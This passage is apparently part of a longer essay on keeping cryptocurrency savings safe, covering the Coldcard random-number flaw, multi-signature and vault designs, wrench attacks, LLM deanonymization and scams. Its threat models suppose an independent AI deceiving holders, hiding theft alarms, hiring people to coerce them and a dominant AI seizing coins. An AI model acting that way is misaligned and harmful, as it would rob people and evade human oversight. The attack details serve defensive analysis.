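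Cold storage also works only if the device generated a key that is hard to guess. Weak random numbers made some Coldcard keys guessable, as owners of the device found out in late July 2026. One attacker emptied 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes and took 1,082.65 bitcoin, worth about $70 million, according to The Hacker News' *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Flaw Linked to $70 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026). Galaxy Research's *Your Keys Not Your Coins* describes an owner who lost 18.25 bitcoin in seven minutes, even though he kept his Coldcard in a bank's safe-deposit box and had never connected it to the internet.

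In March 2021 the manufacturer, Coinkite, switched to a code library that was supposed to run only with a hardware source of randomness. Block's *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware* explains that, through a small mistake, the library checked whether a certain setting existed but not whether it was switched on. It was off, so the devices used, without warning, a simple software generator that started from a chip number and some clock readings.

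Newer models added randomness from secure chips, but only four bytes of it reached the generator. The usual figure of 72 bits for these models therefore holds only if the thief can't narrow down the clock readings. If he can work out everything except those four bytes, at most 2³² possibilities remain, which is how many LuBian's software could produce.

### Several keys for one payment

Spending from a multi-signature address requires signatures from a set number of keys, such as any two of three. Each key can stay on its own device in a separate place, and the devices can sign days apart. According to *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025), Bitcoin has supported this kind of rule for most of its history, and several companies sell two-of-three arrangements.

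Taproot, Bitcoin's 2021 address format, can hide from people reading the ledger a rule that two of three keys must sign a payment. But a Taproot address shows a public key, and the matching private key can authorise a payment by itself. Anyone able to compute private keys from public ones could therefore spend the money without satisfying the two-of-three rule. The older format is safer for savings because the ledger shows only a hash of the rule until the owner first spends.

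An ordinary Ethereum account has one key, so sharing control requires a smart contract that holds the money and counts approvals. *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* (2026) describes a standard called ERC-4337, which lets a wallet be a contract with its own approval rules. A mistake in that contract can lose the money. Ethereum also lets an ordinary account borrow a contract's code, a feature the Binance thieves misused. The account's original key can still sign alone, so this doesn't replace shared control.

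Setting up a shared address is dangerous because Alice's laptop collects the public keys from all the devices. In *coldcard multisig vulnerability* (2021), benma described how a malicious laptop could substitute a thief's keys, because the Coldcard didn't check that its own key was in the group. An owner who followed every instruction could still send her savings to an address the thief controlled. Coinkite has fixed this, but Alice should still compare the full list of keys on every device before she deposits anything.

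Shamir secret sharing splits one key into pieces instead of using several keys. Suppose the key is 7. Alice picks a random number, say 5, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 5*x*. Her three shares are the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3: 12, 17 and 22. Anyone with two shares can draw the line and read off the key at *x* = 0. A single share reveals nothing about the key, because someone who has only one share could draw a line from it to any key. Strictly, this requires doing the arithmetic on remainders. To require three shares, Alice uses a curve with an *x*² term.

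*Mission Impossible* (2021) describes Vault12, a service that spreads shares of a key across the phones of people the owner recruits. The current Coldcard software can split a wallet into two to nine shares, according to Coldcard's *Current Security Status*. But Alice has to combine the shares in one device before she can spend, and a thief who controls that device gets the whole key. Splitting a weak key doesn't strengthen it either. One Coldcard feature split keys with a random mask from the same faulty generator, so a thief who found the masked half could guess the other.

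Multiparty signing avoids bringing the pieces together. Suppose Alice's phone holds *k*₁ and her laptop holds *k*₂, and the private key is their sum, which neither device ever computes. Each picks its own random number, *r*₁ or *r*₂, and they exchange only the points *r*₁*G* and *r*₂*G*, which add up to *R*. Then each computes its part of the signature:

*s*₁ = *r*₁ + *ek*₁  and  *s*₂ = *r*₂ + *ek*₂

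The sum *s*₁ + *s*₂ is a valid signature for the whole key. (Real systems add steps to stop one party from choosing its numbers after seeing the other's, and use Shamir's method to let any two of three parties sign.) The network receives one ordinary signature, so this works on almost any ledger, including Ethereum, though Ethereum's usual signature formula requires a more complicated calculation. A drawback is that all the parties usually run the same complex program. The method also doesn't work with hash-based signatures, which can't be added together this way, so Bitcoin users may lose it when they change their cryptography.

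### Payments that wait

A time lock stops a coin from moving until a set date, or for a set time after it arrives. Bitcoin has both kinds built in, and Ethereum contracts can do the same. By itself, a time lock does little against theft. If a thief copies Alice's key to a coin locked until 2035, they will race to spend it when the lock ends. Meanwhile, she can't move the coin to a new kind of signature, even if somebody breaks the old one in 2028.

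A delay is much more useful if Alice can cancel the payment during the wait. A vault lets her do this. *Bitcoin vaults with anti-theft recovery/clawback mechanisms* (Bishop, 2019) defines a vault as a set-up that forces both the user and the attacker to go through a public waiting period. MIT Digital Currency Initiative's *A Comparison of Bitcoin Covenant Proposals for Vaults* sets out the usual steps. Alice puts coins in the vault. To spend them, she publishes a transaction that moves them to a waiting stage, and after a set time, such as a week, she can send them to Bob. If she sees coins enter the waiting stage and she didn't start the transaction, she sends them to a recovery address whose keys she keeps somewhere safer.

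Bitcoin can't enforce this directly, because its rules can restrict who may spend a coin but not where the coin goes next. In Bishop's version, Alice works around that by creating a temporary key, using it to sign the payment from the vault to the waiting stage in advance, and then deleting the key. After that, the coins can leave the vault only through the signed payment. But a thief who copied the temporary key before she deleted it can skip the wait, and if Alice loses the signed payment, she loses the coins.

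Several proposals would build vaults into Bitcoin, but the network had adopted none of them as of mid-2026, according to Spark's *Bitcoin Covenant Proposals Compared*. The most direct was OP_VAULT, which bips.dev's *BIP 345* also presents as a defence against physical threats. Its developers withdrew it in May 2025 in favour of a more general proposal. In February 2026, supporters of another proposal, BIP 119, released software to activate it, but Spark's *Bitcoin Covenant Activation* reports no support from miners.

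On Ethereum, a contract can enforce a cancel period today. In both systems, somebody has to watch for theft during that period. If a thief has a 5 per cent chance of getting the spending key, and Alice independently has a 10 per cent chance of missing the alarm, the risk of theft is 0.5 per cent. The risk is higher if one attack can cause both failures. An AI that has taken over her phone may have the spending key and also be able to hide the alarm. The alarm should therefore also go to other people, who can send the coins to the recovery address but nowhere else.

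| Defence | Bitcoin | Ethereum | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold storage | Yes | Yes | The device is honest and made a good key |
| Multi-signature | Built in | By smart contract | One failure can't expose enough keys |
| Shamir sharing | Yes, off the ledger | Yes, off the ledger | The device that joins the shares is clean |
| Multiparty signing | Yes | Yes | The shared program has no serious flaw |
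| Time lock | Built in | By smart contract | The owner won't need the coins sooner |
| Vault with a cancel period | Only with payments signed in advance | By smart contract | Someone notices and cancels in time |

### What extra keys are worth

Suppose a payment needs any *k* of *n* keys (from here on, *k* is this number and not Alice's private key). If a thief gets each key with probability *p*, and the risks are independent, his chance of getting enough keys is

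theft = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* keys out of *n*. Alice loses her money if fewer than *k* keys survive, so the same formula gives the risk of loss if *p* is the chance of losing a key and the sum starts at *n* − *k* + 1.

Suppose each key has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen and a 5 per cent chance of being lost over the period Alice plans to save. If spending requires any two of three keys, a thief gets exactly two with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.71 per cent, and all three with probability 0.05³, or 0.01 per cent. The total is about 0.7 per cent, one-seventh of the risk with a single key. The risk of loss falls just as much, because Alice can still spend the money after losing one key. Requiring all three keys makes theft very unlikely, but Alice then loses access to the money if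 she loses any one of them.

If there is also a 2 per cent chance that one flaw exposes every key, the risk of theft becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × the old risk, which can't fall below 2 per cent however many keys Alice adds. The flaw might be in the devices' software, at a supplier, or in the advice of the person who set everything up. In the last column of the table, each key instead comes from a different maker, and each maker has its own 2 per cent chance of a flaw that exposes its key.

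| Keys needed | Theft | Loss | Theft, with a flaw that all keys share | Theft, with separate makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% | 2.0% | 0.03% |

Requiring five keys instead of three hardly helps if they share a flaw. A five-of-nine setup would lower the theft risk only to 2.0 per cent. With separate makers, the same change cuts the risk by more than three-quarters.

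Ray and Saraswathi also weigh theft against lock-out, and find that the best threshold rises as keys become harder to steal or harder to lose. They assume that if the thief and the owner both have enough keys, each is equally likely to move the coins first. That seems to overstate the owner's chances, since a thief can empty more than a thousand addresses in 41 minutes. If the thief usually moves the coins first, the best threshold is higher.

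### How AI brings out shared flaws

The Coldcard flaw was in public code for more than five years before anyone is known to have used it. Coinkite suspects that the thieves found it with AI, according to Protos' *Coldcard attack*, but nobody has shown this. Coinkite says in *Adding to the Public Record on Our Ongoing Investigation* that its own AI-assisted reviews, including some in the weeks before the theft, missed the flaw. It was at the boundary between two pieces of code, each of which looked correct by itself. Stephen DeLorme, a developer, reported finding it with Claude Opus 5, but only after the thefts had shown that a flaw existed.

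There is better evidence of how quickly the attack spread. According to Bitcoin Optech's *Newsletter #416* (2026), several developers immediately reproduced it with the help of leading AI models. By 4 August, Galaxy Research estimated that at least 15 attackers were using the flaw. A few years earlier, most of these people would probably have needed weeks of specialist work to do the same, and many owners would have moved their coins in that time.

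This is awkward for anyone whose keys are far apart. If the flaw affects two of Alice's three devices, she has to reach two places, generate new keys and move her money before a thief takes it remotely. Moving it would take her four days, as any other payment from this arrangement does.

AI also weakens the assumption that keys fail independently. A human thief may give up after finding only one of Alice's keys. An independent AI could study every keyholder and all their devices at once. Alice would see no sign that it had copied the first key, because one key can't move her coins, and the AI could then wait a year for the second. She can undo its progress by periodically generating new keys and moving her coins to them. A new address made from the same keys wouldn't help.

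Easier searching also makes obscure programs worth attacking. Earlier in July 2026, the security firm Coinspect described another flaw in random numbers, this time in older software wallets. The Hacker News linked it to more than $5 million in thefts since May. Coinkite thinks many other Bitcoin projects need immediate review.

Using different devices reduces the risk of a shared flaw, but two brands may still use the same chip or open-source library. Protection depends on how many keys a single failure can expose. In a two-of-three arrangement, two Coldcards and one other device are no better against the Coldcard flaw than three Coldcards, because two keys are enough to spend. More generally, if spending takes *k* of *n* keys, no single maker, program, building or person should be able to expose *k* keys or destroy more than *n* − *k* of them.

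Alice can remove one shared risk by using dice to make her keys. Fifty rolls of a fair die give about 129 bits of randomness, and Coinkite says that keys made with at least fifty private rolls were safe from its flaw. Rolling the dice is tedious, but she only has to do it once per key.

A weak extra key can still help if it fails in a different way from the others. *Asynchronous Authentication* (2023) modelled a wallet whose keys each had a 1 per cent chance of being lost and a 1 per cent chance of leaking. Adding two keys that could not be lost, but that each had a 30 per cent chance of leaking, cut the chance of failure about tenfold. Such keys help because the owner can require them as an additional obstacle to theft with little risk of being locked out.

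The people who hold the keys also need different sources of advice. If three relatives all ask the same nephew or the same AI assistant whether a payment looks right, a mistake by that adviser, or an attacker who controls the assistant, could lead all three to approve a bad payment. All Bitcoin keys depend on the same elliptic curve, so varying the devices and people doesn't protect against a break in that curve. Keeping the public keys hidden does help, but only until the coins move.

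### Lost keys and heirs

Alice could keep thieves out and still lose the money herself. The best-known estimate of bitcoin lost for good, made by the analysis firm Chainalysis in 2017, is 2.8 to 3.8 million coins. That would be 14 to 19 per cent of all bitcoin in existence today, and many times what the thieves took from Binance. Presidio's count of 1.72 million is lower because it covers only the oldest format.

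These figures are rough because the ledger doesn't record whether an owner still has the key. Analysts mostly infer loss from long inactivity, which doesn't distinguish careful savers from people who have lost their keys. Many of the coins taken from Coldcard wallets had not moved for years, so they may have looked lost until they were stolen. Most of the known losses also date from years when bitcoin was nearly worthless, and people today are probably more careful. Even so, the 5 per cent risk of loss in the table isn't pessimistic.

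Every way of recovering a lost key is also a possible way to steal it. *SoK* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026) reviewed 77 recovery systems and found that recovery shifts trust elsewhere but doesn't remove the need for it. It also found very little evidence about how real users cope, with only three user studies among the 77. The paper distinguishes between getting the old key back and giving control to a new one. If Alice restores an old key from a backup, a thief's copy still works. A contract wallet on Ethereum can replace her key and keep the same address, but on Bitcoin she has to move the coins to a new address.

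*Phoenix* (2021) points out that if she dies without having shared her key, nobody can ever spend her money. A bank would ask her daughter for a death certificate and a will, but the ledger requires a signature made with the key, and a court can't produce one even if it recognises the daughter as the owner. In *Inheritance and Blockchain*, Prost (2022) considers the problem technical, legal and social, and argues that part of the solution has to come from the ledgers.

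Alice could give her daughter enough keys to spend the money now, but then Alice would have to trust her daughter, and everyone who might get into her daughter's devices, for the rest of Alice's life. A time lock is better. Bitcoin can normally require three of five keys, but accept any two once a coin has not moved for a set period, up to about 15 months. While Alice is alive, she restarts the waiting period by moving her coins once a year. If she forgets, the risk of theft in the earlier example rises from 0.12 to 2.3 per cent, while the risk of loss falls to almost zero.

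Ray and Saraswathi find that a threshold that falls over time is usually best, because owners gradually lose keys. But they find that it should rise when attackers gain access to keys much faster than owners lose them. That could well describe the next few years if AI makes theft easier every year. Bitcoin's time locks can't raise the threshold automatically, because they can open a new way to spend a coin but can't close an old one. To raise it, Alice has to move her coins to a new address with a stricter rule.

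### One arrangement, three adversaries

Suppose Alice keeps her savings in a three-of-five Bitcoin address of the older type, which hides the public keys, and never reuses it. The five devices come from makers whose code and chips have little in common, and she made each key with dice. She keeps one device at home and one in a bank, and her daughter, her lawyer and a friend abroad have one each. If the coins don't move for 15 months, any two keys are enough to spend them. Once a year she moves everything to new keys, and everyone who signs checks the new address on their own device. She doesn't use a vault, because on Bitcoin she would have to store signed payments, which she could also lose.

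An AI-assisted thief would probably leave Alice alone, because he would have to break into three unrelated devices, most of them offline, while many other people keep a single key on a phone. Her own mistakes are a larger danger. She might make an error during the yearly move or leave instructions that her daughter can't follow, so she should send a small test payment before each move and have her daughter practise a recovery.

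An independent AI would be much harder to keep out. If its skill and patience raised the chance of getting each key from 5 to 20 per cent, the risk of theft would be 5.8 per cent, even with no shared flaw. At 50 per cent for each key, the risk would also be 50 per cent. Beyond that point, requiring three of five keys is worse than using a single key, because the AI has five targets and needs only three. Its best chance would come during the yearly move, when the devices come out of their drawers and exchange data with laptops. Alice's arrangement could hold for years against such an AI if she keeps replacing weak devices, but she can't set it up in 2026 and then neglect it until she retires.

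Spreading the keys gains Alice some time at most against a dominant AI. The AI could find all five places, send somebody to each, and examine the devices in a laboratory.

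## Could an AI force or persuade the people who hold the keys?

Offline devices and shared keys protect Alice from a thief who wants to take her coins without her help. They protect her much less if she and the people who hold her other keys agree to sign. People may agree because someone has threatened them or a relative, or convinced them that the payment is a good idea. Criminals already use both methods, and an AI could use either without a body.

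### Attacks on holders

Bitcoin users call the use of violence to get someone's keys a "wrench attack". The name comes from a comic strip in which two people decide to beat a password out of its owner with a $5 wrench instead of breaking the encryption. In *Investigating Wrench Attacks*, Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024) counted 105 such attacks in news reports from December 2014 to October 2023, including 38 burglaries, 24 kidnappings, 23 robberies and 6 murders. The attackers got what they wanted in 70 cases and failed in 29. The researchers found that experienced, security-conscious users were among the victims.

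Most of those reports came from a public list kept by Jameson Lopp, a co-founder of the custody company Casa. His list has about 70 attacks for 2025, more than for any earlier year, according to The Block's *A record year for wrench attacks* (2026). The security firm CertiK verified 72 that year, 75 per cent more than in 2024, according to its *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*. The Block's *Crypto 'wrench attacks' persist as total climbs to 52* (2026) gives CertiK's count for the first half of 2026. The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026) gives Chainalysis's own totals of the money taken.

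| Who counted | Period | Attacks | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiK | 2025 | 72 | $41 million in known losses |
| CertiK | First half of 2026 | 52 | $124 million stolen or demanded |
| Chainalysis | 2025 | No total given | $58 million stolen |
| Chainalysis | First half of 2026 | No total given | More than $30 million stolen |

CertiK's $124 million, which looks like a huge jump, includes ransoms that nobody paid. A Chainalysis figure that also includes failed attempts fell from $316 million in 2024 to $180 million in 2025. The number of attacks is rising, but the trend in money depends on what one counts.

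All of these counts rely on attacks becoming public, and many victims keep quiet. Ordekian and colleagues also interviewed ten victims and experts, who described eleven attacks, only two of which the victims had reported to the police. Some reasonably feared that revealing themselves as owners would attract more criminals. In a 2025 talk, *Bitcoin 2025 Wrench Attacks*, Lopp said that some people had been attacked more than once, probably because the first attack put them in the news.

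If only two in eleven attacks worldwide became known, CertiK's 72 cases would imply about 400 attacks in 2025. Ten interviews are far too few to support that estimate, but French figures also suggest undercounting. France's interior minister said in June 2026 that authorities had documented more than 70 violent incidents linked to cryptocurrency, while Chainalysis had found 49 public cases there since the start of 2025.

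Even 400 attacks a year would be a small average risk for the tens of millions of people who hold cryptocurrency. But attackers don't choose victims at random, so some holders face more risk than others.

### How attackers find their victims

Many victims had revealed that they owned cryptocurrency. In the news reports, 27 were professionals or public figures in the industry, and about a quarter of the attacks involved people who had met to trade coins in person. One man interviewed for the study repaid a stranger in bitcoin for a round of beer. The stranger saw the balance on the man's phone, stabbed him and ran off with the phone.

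Relatives and acquaintances carried out five of the eleven attacks described in interviews but only about a tenth of those in the news. The difference suggests that public lists miss many attacks by people the victim knows.

Criminals can also buy lists of owners. In 2024 a French tax official allegedly stole and sold files with the addresses, phone numbers and holdings of wealthy owners. In January 2026 the authorities made the case public, and the tax-reporting firm Waltio disclosed a leak affecting about 50,000 users. Chainalysis considers the stolen data the most likely reason for the recent attacks in France. Publicity may also have given other criminals the idea.

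Exchanges hold similar records because governments require them to identify their customers. One person interviewed by Ordekian and colleagues called these records "a shopping list for criminals". According to Bloomberg reporting quoted in *Wrench Attacks* (2026), criminals bribed Coinbase customer-support workers in India and got customers' names, home addresses, images of identity documents and account balances. Coinbase said the leak affected less than 1 per cent of its monthly users, but hiding their keys well did little to protect those users.

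### Can a holder still hide?

Dai's b-money assumed that force is useless against people whom nobody can identify or find. Bitcoin's ledger contains no names, but its users can still be identified and found in other ways. A gang that learns that Alice owns a lot of bitcoin and where she lives can threaten her without knowing which Bitcoin address is hers.

An AI could use the ledger to estimate how much a person holds. When Alice paid Bob, he learned that a coin of 1.2 bitcoin had been hers and could guess which new address received her change. Analysts extend such guesses by grouping addresses with similar amounts, timing and habits. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of this research, describes an AI model trained on sequences of Ethereum transactions to do this grouping. If a leaked exchange file links one address in a group to a customer, an AI could link the rest of the group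 to that customer too.

AI can also identify people from what they write. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the names and links, summarised what each person had written, and gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67 per cent), and about 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

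The researchers point out that people who link to their own LinkedIn page are easier to find than people who are trying to hide. As far as they could verify, the agent identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted for privacy.

Even a much lower success rate would be useful to a gang. It could investigate 10,000 accounts on a bitcoin forum for $40,000, at four dollars each. If the agent named one in twenty, the gang would have 500 names. At the accuracy in the Hacker News test, about 50 of those names would be wrong, and those people might face violence over coins they had never owned.

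The search also works in the other direction, from a known person to an anonymous account. Given a LinkedIn profile and 89,000 forum accounts, the best version of the method found the right account 45 per cent of the time, with only 1 per cent of its answers being wrong matches. An older method, which compared lists of attributes such as employers and programming languages, found the right account 0.1 per cent of the time.

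Models may be able to identify an anonymous writer without searching the web. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts without web access or a list of candidates. It named the reviewer behind 55 per cent of 15,000 unpublished conference reviews, and the username behind 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users. A username can connect an anonymous remark about bitcoin to years of other posts, though it is not a home address.

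People who have written little online are much safer from this method. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, named fewer than 2 per cent of authors it had labelled as unfamiliar. For people who have already written a lot, deleting old posts doesn't remove that text from models already trained on it, and having an AI rewrite new posts helps only partly.

Language models are also good at matching records that contain very little writing. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested AI agents on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. With the fewest clues, the agents identified 79 per cent of people, compared with 56 per cent for an older method. Lists of payments, like lists of ratings, record what someone chose and when, so similar agents would probably do well on ledgers too.

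Someone who can watch internet traffic has a more direct method, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Time Tells All*, demonstrated without a language model. Most wallet programs send payments through a company's server and ask it soon afterwards whether the payment has gone through. The contents are encrypted, but an observer can see when the question was asked. He

1. lists every address on the ledger that made a payment shortly before that moment;
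2. does the same the next time the wallet asks;
3. keeps only the addresses that appear on every list.

After three or four payments, this singled out the right address more than 95 per cent of the time for people who pay infrequently. The observer then knows which internet connection the owner used, and the internet provider usually knows whose home that is. An internet provider or a government can watch traffic on this scale, but an ordinary gang can't, and an independent AI would first have to break into a provider's systems.

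Privacy coins such as Monero hide much of what the ledger would otherwise reveal, so Bob couldn't follow Alice's change or estimate her savings. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) notes that some ledgers may achieve full anonymity, but that people can lose it when they exchange coins for ordinary money. Bob could also learn that Alice owns a privacy coin from an exchange's records, her tax return, or a remark she made at a party. The coin's privacy could then make an attack worse, because she would find it harder to prove that she had handed over everything.

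Dai's premise therefore fails for most holders, who bought coins under their own names. It may hold for someone who earned coins anonymously, never discussed them, and spends them without revealing a name or delivery address. But that person can enjoy very little of the wealth without risking being identified.

### What the attacker expects to gain

A gang deciding whether to rob Alice has to guess what it will get and what could go wrong. If *p* is the chance that she pays, *A* the amount, *C* the cost of the attack, *q* the chance of being caught and *L* the loss that this would mean to the gang, the expected gain is

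*pA* − *C* − *qL*

Suppose a gang thinks Alice has $400,000 and puts her chance of paying at 26 per cent, the share of attempts that produced a payment in the first half of 2026, according to Chainalysis. The attack costs $20,000, and the gang expects a 20 per cent chance of prison, which it counts as a $300,000 loss. Its expected gain is $104,000 − $20,000 − $60,000, or $24,000. If delays and shared keys cut the chance of payment to 10 per cent, the gang should expect to lose $40,000. But if it thinks she has $2 million, it should expect to gain $120,000 even at 10 per cent.

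The gang has to decide whether an attack is worthwhile before it knows how Alice stores her coins, so her precautions may prevent a payment without preventing the attack. Recent figures fit this pattern. The share of attempts that produced a payment fell from 67 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2025 and 26 per cent in early 2026, while the number of known attacks rose. Chainalysis thinks the fall reflects less selective attackers in France, so it isn't evidence that better storage defeated them.

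If nearly everyone used delays, criminals would learn that holders can rarely pay quickly. Bank customers already benefit in this way, because robbers know that a large forced transfer may not go through. Alice's delay protects other holders a little by making the crime less profitable on average, but she can't count on them to use delays too.

The chance of prison may also deter the organisers less than the people they send. French authorities had made about 200 arrests by mid-2026, yet the attacks continued. In September, police arrested four people suspected of ordering attacks on holders. Three were already in prison and had allegedly directed the attacks from their cells through social networks, according to *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d’enlèvements liés aux cryptomonnaies* (Loupia, 2026).

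### When the victim really can't pay

Casa, which sells shared-key storage and so has a commercial interest in the claim, argues that the only guard against coercion is for owners to have no immediate access to their savings. The principle is sound, because a robber can make Alice do anything she could do herself during the robbery.

Even a short delay can stop a forced transfer. Ordekian and colleagues found two cases in which attackers forced a victim to start a transfer, but the exchange held it for 24 hours and the victim stopped it. A longer delay also makes kidnapping more dangerous for the kidnappers. In one French case, kidnappers held a magistrate and her mother for about 30 hours to make the magistrate's partner pay, while 160 police officers searched for them. The women escaped by banging on a garage door. AFP's *French police arrest six over crypto-linked magistrate kidnapping*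 also covers the kidnapping of a company owner's father in Paris, whom police freed after 58 hours. A seven-day delay would have outlasted both kidnappings.

Such a delay might not have spared the victims. The father's kidnappers cut off one of his fingers. If Alice tells a gang that she can't pay for a week, she may be telling the truth, but someone who could pay at once would say the same thing. As long as the gang can't tell the difference, it has a reason to hurt her to see whether her answer changes.

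So being unable to pay protects her during an attack only if she can prove it. With her three-of-five arrangement, she could show the gang the rule that requires three keys, but she couldn't prove that the other keys aren't in her attic. A time lock is more convincing, because anyone can check on the ledger that no key will move the coins before a certain date. But the gang can also see how much she has and when to come back.

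A vault that lets someone cancel a payment may not help when the owner is a hostage. Alice's daughter may see the alarm and have a week to send the coins to safety. But if the gang is still holding Alice, it can threaten to kill her unless the payment goes through, and her daughter will probably let it.

For the same reason, distance alone doesn't make a good co-signer. A gang that can't reach Alice's friend abroad can still send the friend a photograph of Alice tied to a chair. The magistrate's partner wasn't at home when the kidnappers came, so they sent him a photo of her. Attackers also target relatives or acquaintances instead of the holder. They did so in 25 to 30 per cent of cases by early 2026, and in more than 40 per cent in France, according to Chainalysis figures reported by The Block. If Alice gives her daughter a key, she may make her daughter a target.

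A company with a fixed rule is harder to force or persuade than someone who loves the owner. *Wrench Attacks* quotes the founder of a large cryptocurrency project who has put his holdings in vaults at four institutions. Each requires him to sign in person and then wait seven days, so getting everything out takes a month. This is probably the best protection against violence in use today, but he has given up self-custody and now has to trust four companies that can refuse to pay him.

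A cheaper option is a decoy wallet, which holds a small sum that Alice can surrender while pretending it is all she has. Casa considers decoys questionable, but some bluffs have worked. The failed attacks that Ordekian and colleagues studied include cases where the victim gave false access details or the wallet was empty. But those cases date from before criminals could allegedly buy French tax files, and a gang that has read Alice's tax return won't be satisfied with a $5,000 decoy. Decoys also make things worse for people who don't use them, because once robbers know the trick, someone who has handed over everything can't convince them that there is no second wallet.

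### Persuasion

Scams take far more money than violence does. Burns Koven (2026) told a US Senate committee that Chainalysis estimates cryptocurrency scams took $17 billion in 2025. That is nearly 300 times what Chainalysis says violent criminals took. But the victims differ, since many people who lose money to scams buy cryptocurrency only because the scammer tells them to.

Experienced holders fall for scams too. In August 2024, callers pretending to be support staff from Google and the exchange Gemini told a man in Washington that his accounts were under attack. They got him to share his screen and took more than 4,100 bitcoin, worth over $230 million. Other criminals soon learned who had the money, and six men dragged one thief's parents from their car to make him hand over his share.

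Thieves also target companies' staff. Before the October 2026 theft from Binance, the thieves used a fake job interview to get malicious software onto an engineer's work computer. According to TechRadar's *Forget a simple mugging*, hackers posed as a trading firm, met staff of the trading platform Drift at several conferences, and later took about $280 million from the platform.

Experiments suggest that AI can already do much of the talking that scams require. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel and colleagues had participants chat for a week with partners they had not met, without telling them that some were AI agents. When the partners then made a harmless request, 46 per cent of participants complied with the AI's and 18 per cent with the human's. The study was small, but it tested the slow building of trust that romance and investment scams depend on. The researchers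 also interviewed 145 people who had worked in the scam business and estimated that 87 per cent of the work was routine conversation that AI could take over.

In another 2025 experiment, by Schoenegger and colleagues, people took a quiz for money while a partner tried to persuade them to choose particular answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans who were paid for success, whether it argued for correct answers or wrong ones. People who relied on it when it argued for wrong answers earned less. This is a mild version of Dai's fear that an AI could persuade owners to abandon their own goals.

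Cloned voices make it easier to impersonate someone the victim trusts. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played people pairs of recordings, and the listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 per cent of the time. A caller with a few recordings of Alice's daughter could use the daughter's voice to ask Alice to approve a payment, then call the daughter in Alice's voice and ask for a second approval.

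None of these studies asked people to hand over their life savings, which they would presumably guard more carefully than a quiz answer. The models were also much weaker than today's. The results are enough to show that Alice shouldn't rely on recognising an AI by its manner.

Alice's safeguards work differently against deception than against violence. She doesn't have to convince a scammer that she can't pay, and if her money is locked for a week, he may lose interest. The delay also gives her time to calm down and talk to somebody. But a victim of deception will help the thief. If Alice believes she is rescuing her savings, she will call her lawyer, reassure her daughter and ignore the alarm.

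The most useful protection is therefore a rule that nobody approves a payment on the strength of a call or message, however urgent or familiar it sounds. Each co-signer should hear the reason from Alice in person, or call her back on a number they already had and ask for a phrase they agreed on face to face. These checks stop an AI that clones Alice's voice, but not one that has spent three months convincing Alice herself. She would pass both checks, so her co-signers would have to be willing to refuse her.

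### An AI that hires people

An independent AI can get people to do the physical things it can't do itself. The suspects in the French prisons allegedly chose victims, recruited attackers and gave instructions from their cells. An AI with money and a messaging account could do the same, and the people it hired wouldn't have to know they were working for an AI.

An AI's main advantage in the coercer's calculation is in *qL*. Police could imprison the people it hired, but not an AI that ran copies elsewhere. It might still lose some of those copies or its money, but it would have much less to lose than a human organiser. It could also find victims cheaply with the methods that identified forum users.

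Hired criminals, however, may keep the coins, talk to the police or demand more money. Deception avoids these risks, and an AI can attempt it thousands of times at once. A human scammer has to decide whether Alice is worth three months of conversation, whereas an AI might be able to try for a few dollars' worth of computing. An independent AI would therefore probably begin with deception and use violence only against very rich holders, or those whose co-signers it had failed to deceive.

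### When the adversary controls everything else

A dominant AI that controlled the police, the food supply or the electricity could use that control to coerce the people who hold the keys. A week's delay helps against ordinary kidnappers because it gives the police time to find them, but it wouldn't help if the police worked for the kidnapper. The AI could hold Alice and all her co-signers at once, or stop their food deliveries and wait. With only cryptography to protect them, all they could do is refuse to sign and accept the consequences.

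A supporter of cryptographic money can reply that such a refusal still lets Alice bargain. The AI can take her house by removing her, but it needs her consent to get her coins, because it can never get them if it kills everyone who knows the keys.

This reply has some merit if the AI values the coins and can't use unlimited violence. It might need bitcoin to pay a rival state or another AI that it doesn't control, or it might have agreed to obey laws it would lose a lot by breaking. Alice could then bargain for as much as the coins are worth to the AI. But refusing gives her less leverage as the AI gains power. An AI that controls everything she needs probably has little use for her money, since it can already take whatever the money would buy.

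To bargain with the AI, Alice must also be able to transfer her coins, and if she can do that, the AI can try to force her to. She could give up that ability by destroying her keys or locking the coins for fifty years. The AI would then gain nothing by threatening her, but she could no longer sell it the coins.

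## Who could freeze, reverse or block payments on the ledger?

Alice can't spend her coins unless other people's computers accept her payments. On Bitcoin, miners choose which payments go into each block. On Ethereum, people who have locked up ether as a deposit make that choice. An adversary with enough mining power or enough locked ether could block Alice's payments or undo recent ones without knowing her keys.

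### What a majority of miners can do

When there are two valid chains of blocks, Bitcoin's computers follow the one that took more work to make. A miner with more computing power than all the others combined can build a rival chain in private that will eventually overtake the public one.

Suppose such a miner deposits 1,000 bitcoin at an exchange, swaps them for ether and withdraws the ether. He then publishes a longer chain in which he sent the same bitcoin to himself instead. The exchange's computers switch to the new chain, and his deposit disappears. He signed both payments with his own key, so he didn't have to forge anything. This is called a double-spend, and the victim is whoever accepted the first payment.

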